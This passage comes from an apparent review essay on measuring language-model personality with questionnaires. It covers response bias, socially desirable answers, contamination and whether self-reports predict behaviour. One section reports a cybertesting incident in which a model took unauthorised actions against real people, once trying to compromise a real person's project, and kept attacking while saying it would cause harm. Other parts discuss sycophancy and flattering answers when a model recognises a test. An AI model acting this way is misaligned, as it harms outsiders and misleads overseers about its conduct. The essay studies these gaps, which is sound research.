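Here *x* is the number the respondent chooses, and *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's level of the trait is *θ*, on the same scale. The keying, *k*, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The response bias, *b*, is how far the respondent leans towards the high end regardless of content, and is negative if the respondent leans towards the low end. Random error is *ε*.

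Ignoring error, a model with a moderate trait level (*θ* = 3) and a bias of +1 answers 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 to forward items and 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 to reverse items, so it agrees both that it worries and that it keeps its cool. A person with *θ* = 4 and no bias answers 3 + 1 = 4 to the forward items but 3 − 1 = 2 to the reverse items. To score the test, a psychologist first subtracts each reverse answer from 6, so that a high number always means more neuroticism.

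| | Model (*θ* = 3, *b* = +1) | Person (*θ* = 4, *b* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to forward items | 4 | 4 |
| Answer to reverse items | 4 | 2 |
| Score from forward items only | 4 | 4 |
| Score from reverse items only | 2 | 4 |
| Score from equal numbers of both | 3 | 4 |

On a test with only forward items, the model and the person look equally neurotic. A balanced test measures each one's trait level correctly.

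The same equation shows how to find out what drives the differences within a whole group. Over many items the errors average out, so a respondent's average answer is *F* = *θ* + *b* on forward items and *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on reverse items. The trait raises one average and lowers the other, while the bias raises both. Across respondents, then,

Cov(*F*, *R*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*).

If people differ mainly in how much they worry, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they pick high numbers, it is positive. When trait and bias are independent, *F* and *R* each have a variance of Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*), so the correlation is

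*ρ* = (Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)) / (Var(*b*) + Var(*θ*)).

Rearranging this gives the share of variance due to bias, (1 + *ρ*) / 2. A correlation of −1 means bias contributes nothing, and a correlation of 0 means trait and bias contribute equally.

### What 56 models and 20,993 people answered

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 post-trained models. Forty-six have publicly downloadable weights, and the other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The researchers tested the models without assigning them a persona, and presented each item in a new conversation at temperature zero. For comparison, they used archived answers to the same questionnaire from 20,993 people. The table shows the correlations between forward and reverse averages.

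| Trait | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations stay clearly positive without them. Many reverse items contain a negation, which language models handle unreliably, but this doesn't explain the result either, because dropping those items changed the correlations by no more than 0.08.

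Like factors, these percentages describe only how models differ. If post-training had made every model equally calm, bias would account for all of the variation. Here, though, the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint of the scale, meaning that most models showed no strong trait in either direction.

"A tendency to agree" also describes only some of the models, since others leaned towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy is the cause, because a trained habit of agreeing should push all the models the same way. They have no firm alternative explanation. Other research also finds no general habit of saying yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,578 pairs of questions in which nine models mostly lacked the human pattern of agreement. It also describes one with 37,975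 variations in which models leaned towards "No" in English. The same paper found that current models still have extreme preferences for one answer in yes-or-no questions. Engineers can often correct for such a preference by measuring how the model answers a question with no content, then adjusting its other answers.

### How the choice of items makes a profile

Bias alone can give a test high internal consistency. Meyer and colleagues showed this with 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of risk-taking, which included questionnaires and choices between gambles. In a gambling task, the equivalent of a reverse item is a problem in which the risky option is A instead of B. If B is always the risky option, a model that always picks B will seem to prefer risk.

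The proportion of reverse items in the 29 instruments ranged from none to half, and it correlated −0.95 with how strongly the models' answers to different items agreed. On instruments with almost no reverse items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero.

The response model predicts a pattern like this. After scoring, the bias raises the score on every forward item and lowers it on every reverse item. If the answers contain bias but no trait, two items with the same keying correlate positively and two with opposite keying correlate negatively. With a proportion *p* of reverse items on a long test, the average correlation shrinks to about (1 − 2*p*)² of its original value. An average of 0.61 would fall to 0.22 with one item in five reversed, and to 0.02 with two in five. In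 people the link was much weaker, with a correlation of −0.41, because a trait still kept their answers to balanced instruments consistent.

The result held in ten versions of the procedure, which differed in whether the model saw earlier items, how the researchers extracted its answer, and which end of the scale came first. Small and large open models behaved almost identically.

Anyone who chooses the items can choose much of the profile. In the worked example, a researcher could report a neuroticism score anywhere from 2 to 4 for the same model by changing the mix of items, while the person would score 4 every time. This can happen without dishonesty, because many published questionnaires contain few or no reverse items. Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles on 14 instruments and calculated an index of the bias behind the gap. People averaged 0.09 on the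 index, open models 0.48 and proprietary models 0.23. Even the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 shifted substantially.

Each model's bias was fairly stable within one type of instrument, so a profile can be repeatable and still consist largely of bias. This matters for studies that use repeatability as their main check. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, two Claude models had very similar profiles, low on dominance and relatively high on prosocial scales, which the researchers interpreted as an "alignment-shaped response tendency". That description is cautious, but two models from one company could also resemble each other because they share a bias in how they answer. Separate scores for the forward and reverse items would help show whether they do.

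*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, published in November 2026, reports high neuroticism in almost all of its 22 models. The researchers tested stability by repeating each questionnaire at several temperatures, but a consistent bias would also produce stable scores. Some of the questionnaires, such as the GAD-7 and the 90-item Symptom Checklist, list only symptoms, so a model that tends to choose higher numbers will look ill on all of them.

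The standard remedy is to balance the keying, or to estimate trait and bias separately with a formula like the one above. Meyer and colleagues also suggest printing the answer scale backwards for half of the items, which would be easier but which nobody has tried. (Printing it backwards for all of them made little difference.) But balancing only removes the bias from the score. If the answers on a balanced test aren't consistent with one another, a score of 3 is no more evidence of moderate neuroticism than a 4 was of high neuroticism.

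### Larger and newer models

The open models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models people use now. Within that range, bigger models had slightly less bias, but the correlations with size (−0.14 to −0.25) could be chance. The proprietary models were less biased. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to say whether differences among the best ones reflect traits. The researchers also tested them in April and May 2026, before the current generation came out.

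Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested newer models in *Probable but Not Valid*, an October follow-up to their audit of models as substitutes for people in workplace surveys. They gave 47 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, descriptions of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 survey items as those employees. On an index that balances forward and reverse items, the median model agreed more than people did by 0.21 human standard deviations. An earlier, faulty version of the index had put the difference at 1.29, so its measured size depends heavily on the scoring.

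So the average lean towards agreement is now small, at least in this task. But differences between models may still not reflect traits. The median can be near zero even when some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, and these models were playing employees instead of answering in their default persona.

The results for GPT-6 Luna are harder to reconcile with the idea that each model has one fixed bias. It shifted towards agreement by 0.53 standard deviations when it wrote its answers as text, and by 1.48 when it was served as a "decision model", which returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. The two versions also differed in the language of the employee descriptions and in the service that ran them, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that the weights were the same. Still, an assessor who measures a model's bias through one interface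 should not assume that a correction based on that measurement will work in another.

### Individual differences that are not bias

If bias explains so much, models might have no individual character at all. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for some outside questionnaires. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 English words on 14 properties, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. With five repetitions this came to 74.9 million ratings. They split each one into parts:

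rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

The "word" part is what all the models agree on. The "model" part is bias, such as when a model rates every word one point more exciting than the others do. The interaction, model × word, is called idiosyncrasy, and the repetitions separate it from noise. If a model repeatedly rates "thunderstorm" higher and "wedding" lower than its bias would predict, the difference is specific to those words and can't come from a preference for high numbers.

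Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 32.1 per cent for the shared part. Its share ranged from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for how masculine or feminine it is. Idiosyncrasy was also coherent, in that predicting a model's quirks on one property from its own quirks on the other 13 explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as predicting them from other models' quirks.

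This is good evidence that models differ in more than their use of the scale. It is less clear that the differences deserve a word like "character". A list of 100,000 words contains many rare ones, and a model that misunderstands a rare word will probably misjudge it on several properties at once, so its errors would also look coherent. Repeating the analysis with only common words would test this. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the quirks predict anything a model does outside the rating task. Without evidence that they do, the quirks are useful for telling models apart but not for predicting their behavior.

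### Answers that make a good impression

Balanced keying does not correct for socially desirable responding, the tendency to give answers that other people approve of. If a model with a neuroticism of 3 shifts every answer one point towards the admirable side, it answers 2 to "I worry about things" and 4 to "I keep my cool". The second item is reverse-scored, so both answers count as 2, as they would for a respondent who really is calm. The formula that separates trait from bias counts this shift as trait, so even the 10 to 19 per cent of variation it attributes to traits may partly reflect socially desirable responding.

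Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, measured the effect by changing how many of 100 Big Five items a model saw at once. GPT-4 scored 2.87 on neuroticism with one item per message and 2.02 with twenty, while its scores on the other four traits rose. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to the 88th percentile. Every model they tested shifted in the same direction, although Llama 2 hardly changed.

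The researchers attribute the change to models recognising the test. When given five random items from a personality survey, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source more than 90 per cent of the time. Scores shifted about as much when a message announced a Big Five survey but contained only one item, so the effect doesn't require a long list. But recognising a test doesn't always lead models to give flattering answers, as shown by the chatbots that reported anxiety to a warm therapist.

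Rewording or shuffling the items did not remove the effect. Reversing all of them roughly halved it, to 0.54 standard deviations. These models are now old, and the effect sizes may not hold for newer ones.

Psychologists have long tried to detect such answers with statements that are too good to be true. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from the Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". The method works less well on chatbots because, while a person who agrees is probably flattering himself, a chatbot that agrees may be fairly describing how its developer trained it.

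Forced choice is a more promising remedy. The respondent reads two statements that are about equally flattering but concern different traits, such as being tidy and being imaginative, and indicates which fits better. The respondent can then no longer claim every virtue. With simple scoring, however, each point for tidiness is a point lost for imagination, so everyone ends up with the same total. Psychometricians avoid this with a statistical model that estimates how strongly each statement appeals to the respondent, so that different respondents can be compared on a common scale.

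Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a test from 30 matched pairs. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, scores shifted significantly in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with only 4 of the 45 with forced choice.

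The improvement is probably real but smaller than those counts suggest. Okada and colleagues divided each average shift by how much the shifts varied between characters, so a noisier test shows a smaller effect, and the forced-choice version collected 30 answers instead of 60. It also reproduced the characters' intended profiles somewhat less accurately, though most of the correlations were still at least 0.50. The experiment tested faking on instruction, so it doesn't show whether forced choice also reduces the shift that occurs when a model recognizes a questionnaire without being told, which matters more to an assessor.

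### Questionnaires in the training text

A model's training data may also include the questionnaire it is later given. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs of this in 21 models, using four popular questionnaires on personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

The models seldom reproduced items word for word, partly because some refused to. When the researchers removed the key word from an item, the models supplied it 41 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. The models almost always correctly identified the trait an item belonged to (an average F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). When given a target score for an item and asked to choose the answer that would produce it, they missed by 0.44 of a point on average, and the best models missed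 by about 0.1.

Not all of this requires memory. Anyone who knows the word "extraversion" can assign "is talkative" to it and work out how to score high without having seen the questionnaire. Filling in missing words is better evidence of memory, although some of the words are easy to guess. Newly written items, which a model cannot have memorized, would show how much it can do by understanding alone.

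Han and colleagues establish that models could manipulate their scores, but they did not measure how much memory changes scores when nobody sets a target, and the size of that effect is unknown. Examination boards deal with leaked questions by writing parallel forms (new items of the same difficulty and content) and keeping them secret until the exam. An assessor could do the same and compare a model's scores on the published and unpublished forms. A large gap would point to memory, but a small one would not show that the answers were candid, since paraphrased items in experiments by Salecha and colleagues produced just as much flattery as the originals.

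### Order, wording and conversation history

Even if a model has no bias and has never seen the test, its answers may depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as question order and wording. In the largest study of this, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models two personality questionnaires in 250 random orders and 100 paraphrased versions. They collected more than 2 million answers, mostly at a temperature of zero.

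Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering usually made its answers less consistent, because it produced different justifications on different runs. The researchers also replaced human-centred items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but answers to the new items were about as unstable.

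When earlier questions and answers stayed in the context window, models under 50 billion parameters became more variable and larger ones became less so, although there were only four larger models. Question order can affect a model's answers only if the earlier questions are still in the context window. The study of 56 models presented each item in a new conversation, so shuffling the items would not affect the answers.

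The results of Tosato and colleagues are too weak to support their conclusion that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. The variation of 0.3 is for single questions, and a trait score averages about nine of them. If the questions vary independently, the trait score varies by only 0.3 / √9, or 0.1. If a change of order pushes all nine answers the same way, the variation stays at 0.3, so we need to look at the spread of the trait scores themselves. People also change their answers to single questions, but the study compares the models with published human averages, not with people who took the test repeatedly.

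Psychometrics has a well-tested remedy for this problem in generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed after his work on construct validity. The tester deliberately varies order, wording and occasion, estimates how much of the variance each contributes, and calculates how many repetitions a dependable average needs. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between random orders, an average over 25 orders has a standard error of 0.06. That average would precisely estimate how the model answers across such prompts. But a user sees the answer to only one such prompt, so an assessor who wants to predict that answer also has to report the spread.

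## Whether a model's answers about itself predict what it does

A questionnaire score may be useless for predicting how a model behaves in use, even though balanced keying, unpublished items and averaging over many question orders can remove much of the score's error. Serapio-García and colleagues checked criterion validity with a writing task, but the prompt that described the character affected both the score and the writing. Comparisons with more independent measures have mostly found a weak connection or none.

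### The human benchmark

Trait questionnaires predict single acts poorly even in people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of studies and found that questionnaire scores usually correlated with behaviour at only about 0.20 to 0.30. He argued that psychologists had overestimated how consistently people act across situations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit on the correlation with a specific behaviour at about 0.20. If half of a group returns a lost wallet, a correlation of 0.20 means that 60 per cent of those who score above the median on honesty return it, compared with 40 per cent of those who score below.

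Part of the problem is that a single act also depends on mood, luck and the details of the situation. In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that behaviour averaged over many days is much more stable, which makes it easier to predict. If a trait score correlates at *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts correlate at *c* with one another, the score's correlation with their average is

*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*).

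If an honesty score has a correlation of 0.20 with a single act (*r*), and any two acts have a correlation of 0.10 with each other (*c*), the score's correlation with the average of 25 acts is 0.54. The score can therefore predict fairly well how honest someone is over a year, even though it poorly predicts what they will do with one wallet.

Answers also predict behaviour better when the question is about the act itself. In social psychology, the theory of planned behaviour holds that people's behaviour follows from their intentions, and researchers who use it ask about a particular action in a particular context. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, intentions measured this way correlate at about 0.47 with what people later do.

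A correlation of 0.20 is a weak result for a model's behaviour averaged over hundreds of replies, though it would be respectable for a single act by a person.

### Ranking models by their answers

If Big Five scores fail to predict what models do, the reason may be that the traits were borrowed from humans. Contreras tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 items about habits that vary between assistants, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The 240 items that used a rating scale yielded five factors. The factors were highly reliable (Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 or more) and nearly identical in the two halves of the data.

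Each model then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these, and each of three AI judges rated all of them except those from its own company's models. The table shows how closely the three kinds of score agreed about the models.

| Trait | High scorers | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
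|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapt and engage | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | withhold judgment | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | give original, confident opinions | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | add disclaimers and offers | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.20 | 0.53 |

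Because the human ratings were noisy, the highest correlation any questionnaire could have achieved was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. The average correlation was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so the questionnaire predicts poorly on the whole. The evidence about single traits is weaker. The study covered only 25 models, so the true correlation for the boldness scale could be almost 0.5.

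Self-reports fail most clearly on guardedness, because people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick's answers about itself placed it slightly below the average model in guardedness, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

The verbosity score is the partial exception. It reached 71 per cent of the highest possible correlation but hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12). It may instead reflect how often a model adds things nobody asked for, since it correlated at 0.35 with unrequested offers of further help.

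The responsiveness results suggest that validating a questionnaire with AI judges alone can be misleading. Self-reports agreed much better with the AI judges than with people, even after Contreras adjusted for the replies' length and formatting. A developer who used only AI judges would have concluded that the scale worked. The difference in agreement was barely significant, though, and Contreras calls it suggestive.

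A model's answers about itself can also predict the opposite of what it does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores of 16 of them with their behaviour on everyday tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, advised people on 227 moral dilemmas, and recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in whether they said they were black or white. Models that scored lower on sexism or racism tended to show more of it in the tasks. For moral values, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but show more racial bias in their behaviour.

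The questionnaires correlated with one another as they do in people (0.47 between sexism and racism, for example), so researchers who checked them only against each other would have found nothing wrong.

The evidence about racism is better than the evidence about sexism. To measure bias in the housing task, Jung and colleagues compared the incomes, rents, unemployment and other features of the neighbourhoods that models recommended to each group. For the letters, they counted words from lists of gender stereotypes, and their list of "communal" words includes "him" and "her". "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a letter about a woman can look more stereotyped because of grammar alone.

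When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism test. This unreliability could hide a real connection between scores and behaviour, but it would not by itself produce a strong negative one. With only 16 models, however, chance could plausibly explain a correlation weaker than about 0.50. The study gives good reason to distrust a low racism score, but not to treat a low score as a sign of racism.

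### Predicting what one model will do

A questionnaire that can't rank models might still describe one model's priorities, for example that it values kindness more than power. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with eight open models, using 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and those ratings linked many of the replies to values or traits. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, then ranked the values and traits for each model by the likelihood of the replies that expressed them.

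Two values questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, and two Big Five questionnaires agreed at 0.77. Rankings from the questionnaires agreed much less with rankings from the model's replies, at only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they identified with, so the replies had some relation to the traits.

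The probability a model assigns to a reply someone else wrote is only an indirect measure of its behaviour, because a model in use writes its own replies. Long replies are less probable than short ones whatever they express, but correcting for length did not remove the disagreement. The results for single models are much less certain. On the longer Big Five questionnaire, these results ranged from −0.50 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.90 for Qwen 3 235B, and a ranking of only five traits can change a lot by chance.

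Kocielnik and colleagues got better results by testing whether a model's behaviour changes when its self-report does. They ran 11 models 54 times on each of four tasks, varying the temperature, the standing instructions and the policy that the questions referred to, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The questionnaires were based on the theory of planned behaviour, so they asked about the task itself. The models answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation in half of the experiment, and in separate conversations in the other half.

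| Behaviour | Correlation with self-report, same conversation | Separate conversations | Correlation of the behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (yielding to a majority) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (stereotyped associations) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

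The table gives one questionnaire measure for each behaviour. Across all the measures for the first three behaviours, the correlation between answers and behaviour in the same conversation averaged 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The best Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 or 0.07 with behaviour on those tasks.

The sycophancy results show why the single conversation is misleading. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in both arrangements, but their behaviour differed, so answering questions about yielding to others had changed whether they yielded. In Qwen 235B, the pattern of behaviour almost reversed between the two arrangements (a correlation of −0.96). The separate conversations are the relevant test because a user's conversation doesn't normally begin with a questionnaire. In that test, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still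 had clearly positive correlations overall between self-reports and behaviour.

Honesty is the best case for self-report, since most of the correlation remained after the separation. For implicit bias, the correlation was negative. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it produced more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress bias can show a similar reversal. A stable negative correlation can be used for prediction, but anyone who took the answers at face value would predict the opposite of what happened. Including implicit bias lowers the average same-conversation correlation from 0.40 to 0.25.

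This design can't show whether a questionnaire identifies the more honest of two models, because it measures changes within each model as its settings vary. The policy in the questions may also have changed both the answers and the behaviour, especially when they shared a context window.

Assigning a model a character doesn't close the gap between its self-reports and its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 characters, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an elderly or a left-wing person. On one values questionnaire, the models' answers shifted in much the same way as answers differ between real demographic groups, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When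 the comparison used the likelihood of the models' replies to users instead, the similarity was −0.03. A company that writes a character for its chatbot therefore can't use a questionnaire to confirm that the chatbot will act in character.

### Stated preferences and stated judgments

Interviews have a similar problem. Eleos AI Research interviewed Claude Mythos Preview 259 times for an assessment that Anthropic included in the model's system card, and found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which tasks it chose.

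This result is weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems, because the model may not much mind whether it edits a poem or plans a menu. If so, both its stated preference and its choice will be close to random, and they can't agree well. Preferences between harmless and harmful tasks would probably be stronger and easier to predict. By contrast, the 2025 study *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* found that models' stated preferences correlated reliably with how they moved around a virtual environment and which conversation topics they selected. Stated preferences may be good evidence when the options differ enough to matter to the model.

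A more serious gap appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to compromise a real person's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

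In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the worst case in a simulation. During long tasks, a model may work from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person who had no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task from the summary or asked it directly about the situation.

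Adding information changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not its conduct. With about four additions, it said more often than not that continuing the attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, a clear gap remained in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

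The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation rather than asking it to predict its own behaviour. A driver can say truthfully that speeding is dangerous and still speed. Mythos 5 might have predicted its behaviour correctly if asked whether it would continue. However, developers and users often take a sensible answer about harm as a sign that a model will avoid the harm, and in this scenario that inference would have been wrong for Mythos 5.

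### Why answers and conduct differ

The simplest explanation is that a model behaves differently under different prompts, and a questionnaire is one unusual kind of prompt. Contreras found that even rating-scale items and four-option scenarios on the same topics produced unrelated rankings of the 25 models (an average correlation of −0.07).

The attack scenario suggests how a model can give the right answer when asked but not act on it. The models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they continued the attack. A direct question makes the model consider the harm, but the task does not require it to.

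Even when Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real, its reasoning tended to favour finishing the task. When asked whether the project's owner was real, it sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they would need details of the training process to check this.

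Another explanation is that post-training may shape how a model describes itself more than how it acts. Jung and colleagues point out that a blunt statement about women or black people can trigger a model's safety training when a request for a reference letter does not. Song and colleagues have more direct evidence from four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. On a values questionnaire, the value an item concerned accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in a model's answers before tuning and 61 per cent after. When the researchers reworded the items to make the values less obvious, the share stayed at about 45 per cent.

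Training also changed the likelihood of the replies to users, in similar ways across the four pairs. But the values that became stronger in the replies did not match those that became stronger in the questionnaire. So post-training affects conduct as well as self-description, and it seems to teach them as partly separate skills.

Kocielnik and colleagues favour a third explanation, that broad traits are too coarse. In their experiment, the Big Five predicted behaviour poorly, and specific questions predicted it much better. But Contreras also asked about specific habits, in separate conversations, and found almost no connection between answers and behaviour for four of the five traits. The sycophancy questions were also narrow, and they stopped predicting behaviour once the model answered them in a separate conversation. Coarse traits are probably part of the problem, but replacing them isn't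 enough. To test this directly, researchers could give the same models broad and narrow questionnaires, sample their behaviour in new conversations, and compare how well each questionnaire ranks the models.

### Possible replacements

Narrow, task-specific questionnaires are the smallest change and have the best results so far, but it isn't clear when they would be useful. Psychologists ask people about their intentions because watching them for a year is expensive. With a model, running the task often costs little more than asking about it, and shows directly what the model does. A questionnaire would be more useful for situations that are rare, dangerous or hard to stage, such as a long task in which the model could harm someone. The Mythos 5 findings come from a situation like this, and they are the strongest reason not to rely on what a model says when asked.

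Projective tests are designed to hide what they measure. A psychologist shows someone an ambiguous picture, asks for a story about it, and infers traits from the story. GenPT applies this approach to language models. Song and colleagues found some support for disguising a test's purpose. Most of the models they tested easily recognised which trait a Big Five item measured, but could rarely do so for the realistic replies. The researchers then reworded the items to be less obvious, for example changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait then explained 24 per cent of the variation in answers, down from 49. The answers also agreed better, on average, with the likelihood of the replies.

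A disguised test still needs to predict behaviour, and projective tests have a poor record of predicting it in people. A language model's responses are even harder to interpret, because it can write a story about a cruel character simply because cruel characters are common in fiction. A GenPT score should count as evidence of a disposition only if it predicts what the model does in other tasks better than an ordinary questionnaire does.

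The most promising replacement for self-reports is to rate a model's actual output, as in AA-PersonalityBench (October 2026). This method doesn't require a model to describe itself accurately, but the ratings have to be reliable. In Contreras's study, each model's score was based on a median of 37 human ratings, and reliability was 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for verbosity. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and 330 for verbosity.

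AI judges can supply that many ratings cheaply, but they may consistently measure something other than the intended trait. Their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Developers should therefore check AI judges against human raters for each trait.

Ratings of a model's replies to 20 chat prompts can help predict how it will behave in similar chats, but a model that is polite and careful in them may still act recklessly after hours of work with software tools. To predict that, assessors need to observe the model doing such work, preferably without interrupting it with questions.

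## Ethology: watching agents on an island and models talking to themselves

Ethologists study subjects that can't fill in a questionnaire, so their methods don't depend on accurate self-description. Other errors can still mislead an observer.

### Description before explanation

An ethologist studying an unfamiliar species watches it before trying to explain what it does. She turns her notes into an ethogram, a list of behaviours defined precisely enough for someone else to recognise them. Good definitions describe movements, not motives. Observers can easily agree on whether a bird "pecks at the ground twice within five seconds", but "looks for food" assumes a purpose. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, includes both kinds of behaviour in its list. It defines foraging as repeatedly searching for and consuming resources, which anyone with the logs can recognise.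 To recognise a "Deception Strategy", an observer also has to know what the agent believed.

Observers who write down whatever catches their eye will record most fights but little sleep. In 1974 the primatologist Jeanne Altmann compared sampling rules in a paper that became the field's standard guide. *Automated Analysis of Behavioural Variability and Filial Imprinting of Chicks* (2015) describes the two main rules. In focal sampling, the observer follows one individual systematically, which is precise but slow. In scan sampling, the observer checks at regular intervals and records only what is happening then.

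Two people code the same recording separately, then calculate their agreement, often as Cohen's kappa. Even specialists set the boundaries of a behavior differently. *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior* (2021) proposes turning experts' labels into short, readable programs so researchers can see what each expert was responding to.

Ethologists also prefer to watch an animal in the setting that shaped its behaviour. *What do we mean by the dimensionality of behavior?* (2020) describes this as the context in which evolution selected the behaviour. For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent is ordinary use, such as answering questions or fixing code. Watching it on an empty island or in conversation with a copy of itself is more like watching an animal in a zoo.

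### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, divided the question "Why does the animal do that?" into four. He had earlier used cardboard models of adult gulls to make chicks beg. *Animals in Virtual Environments* (2019) counts this experiment among the precursors of virtual-reality studies. The table applies his four questions to a begging chick and to a model that flatters its users.

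| Question | Gull chick | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what sets the behaviour off? | A red spot on the parent's bill | Something in the context window, acting through the activations |
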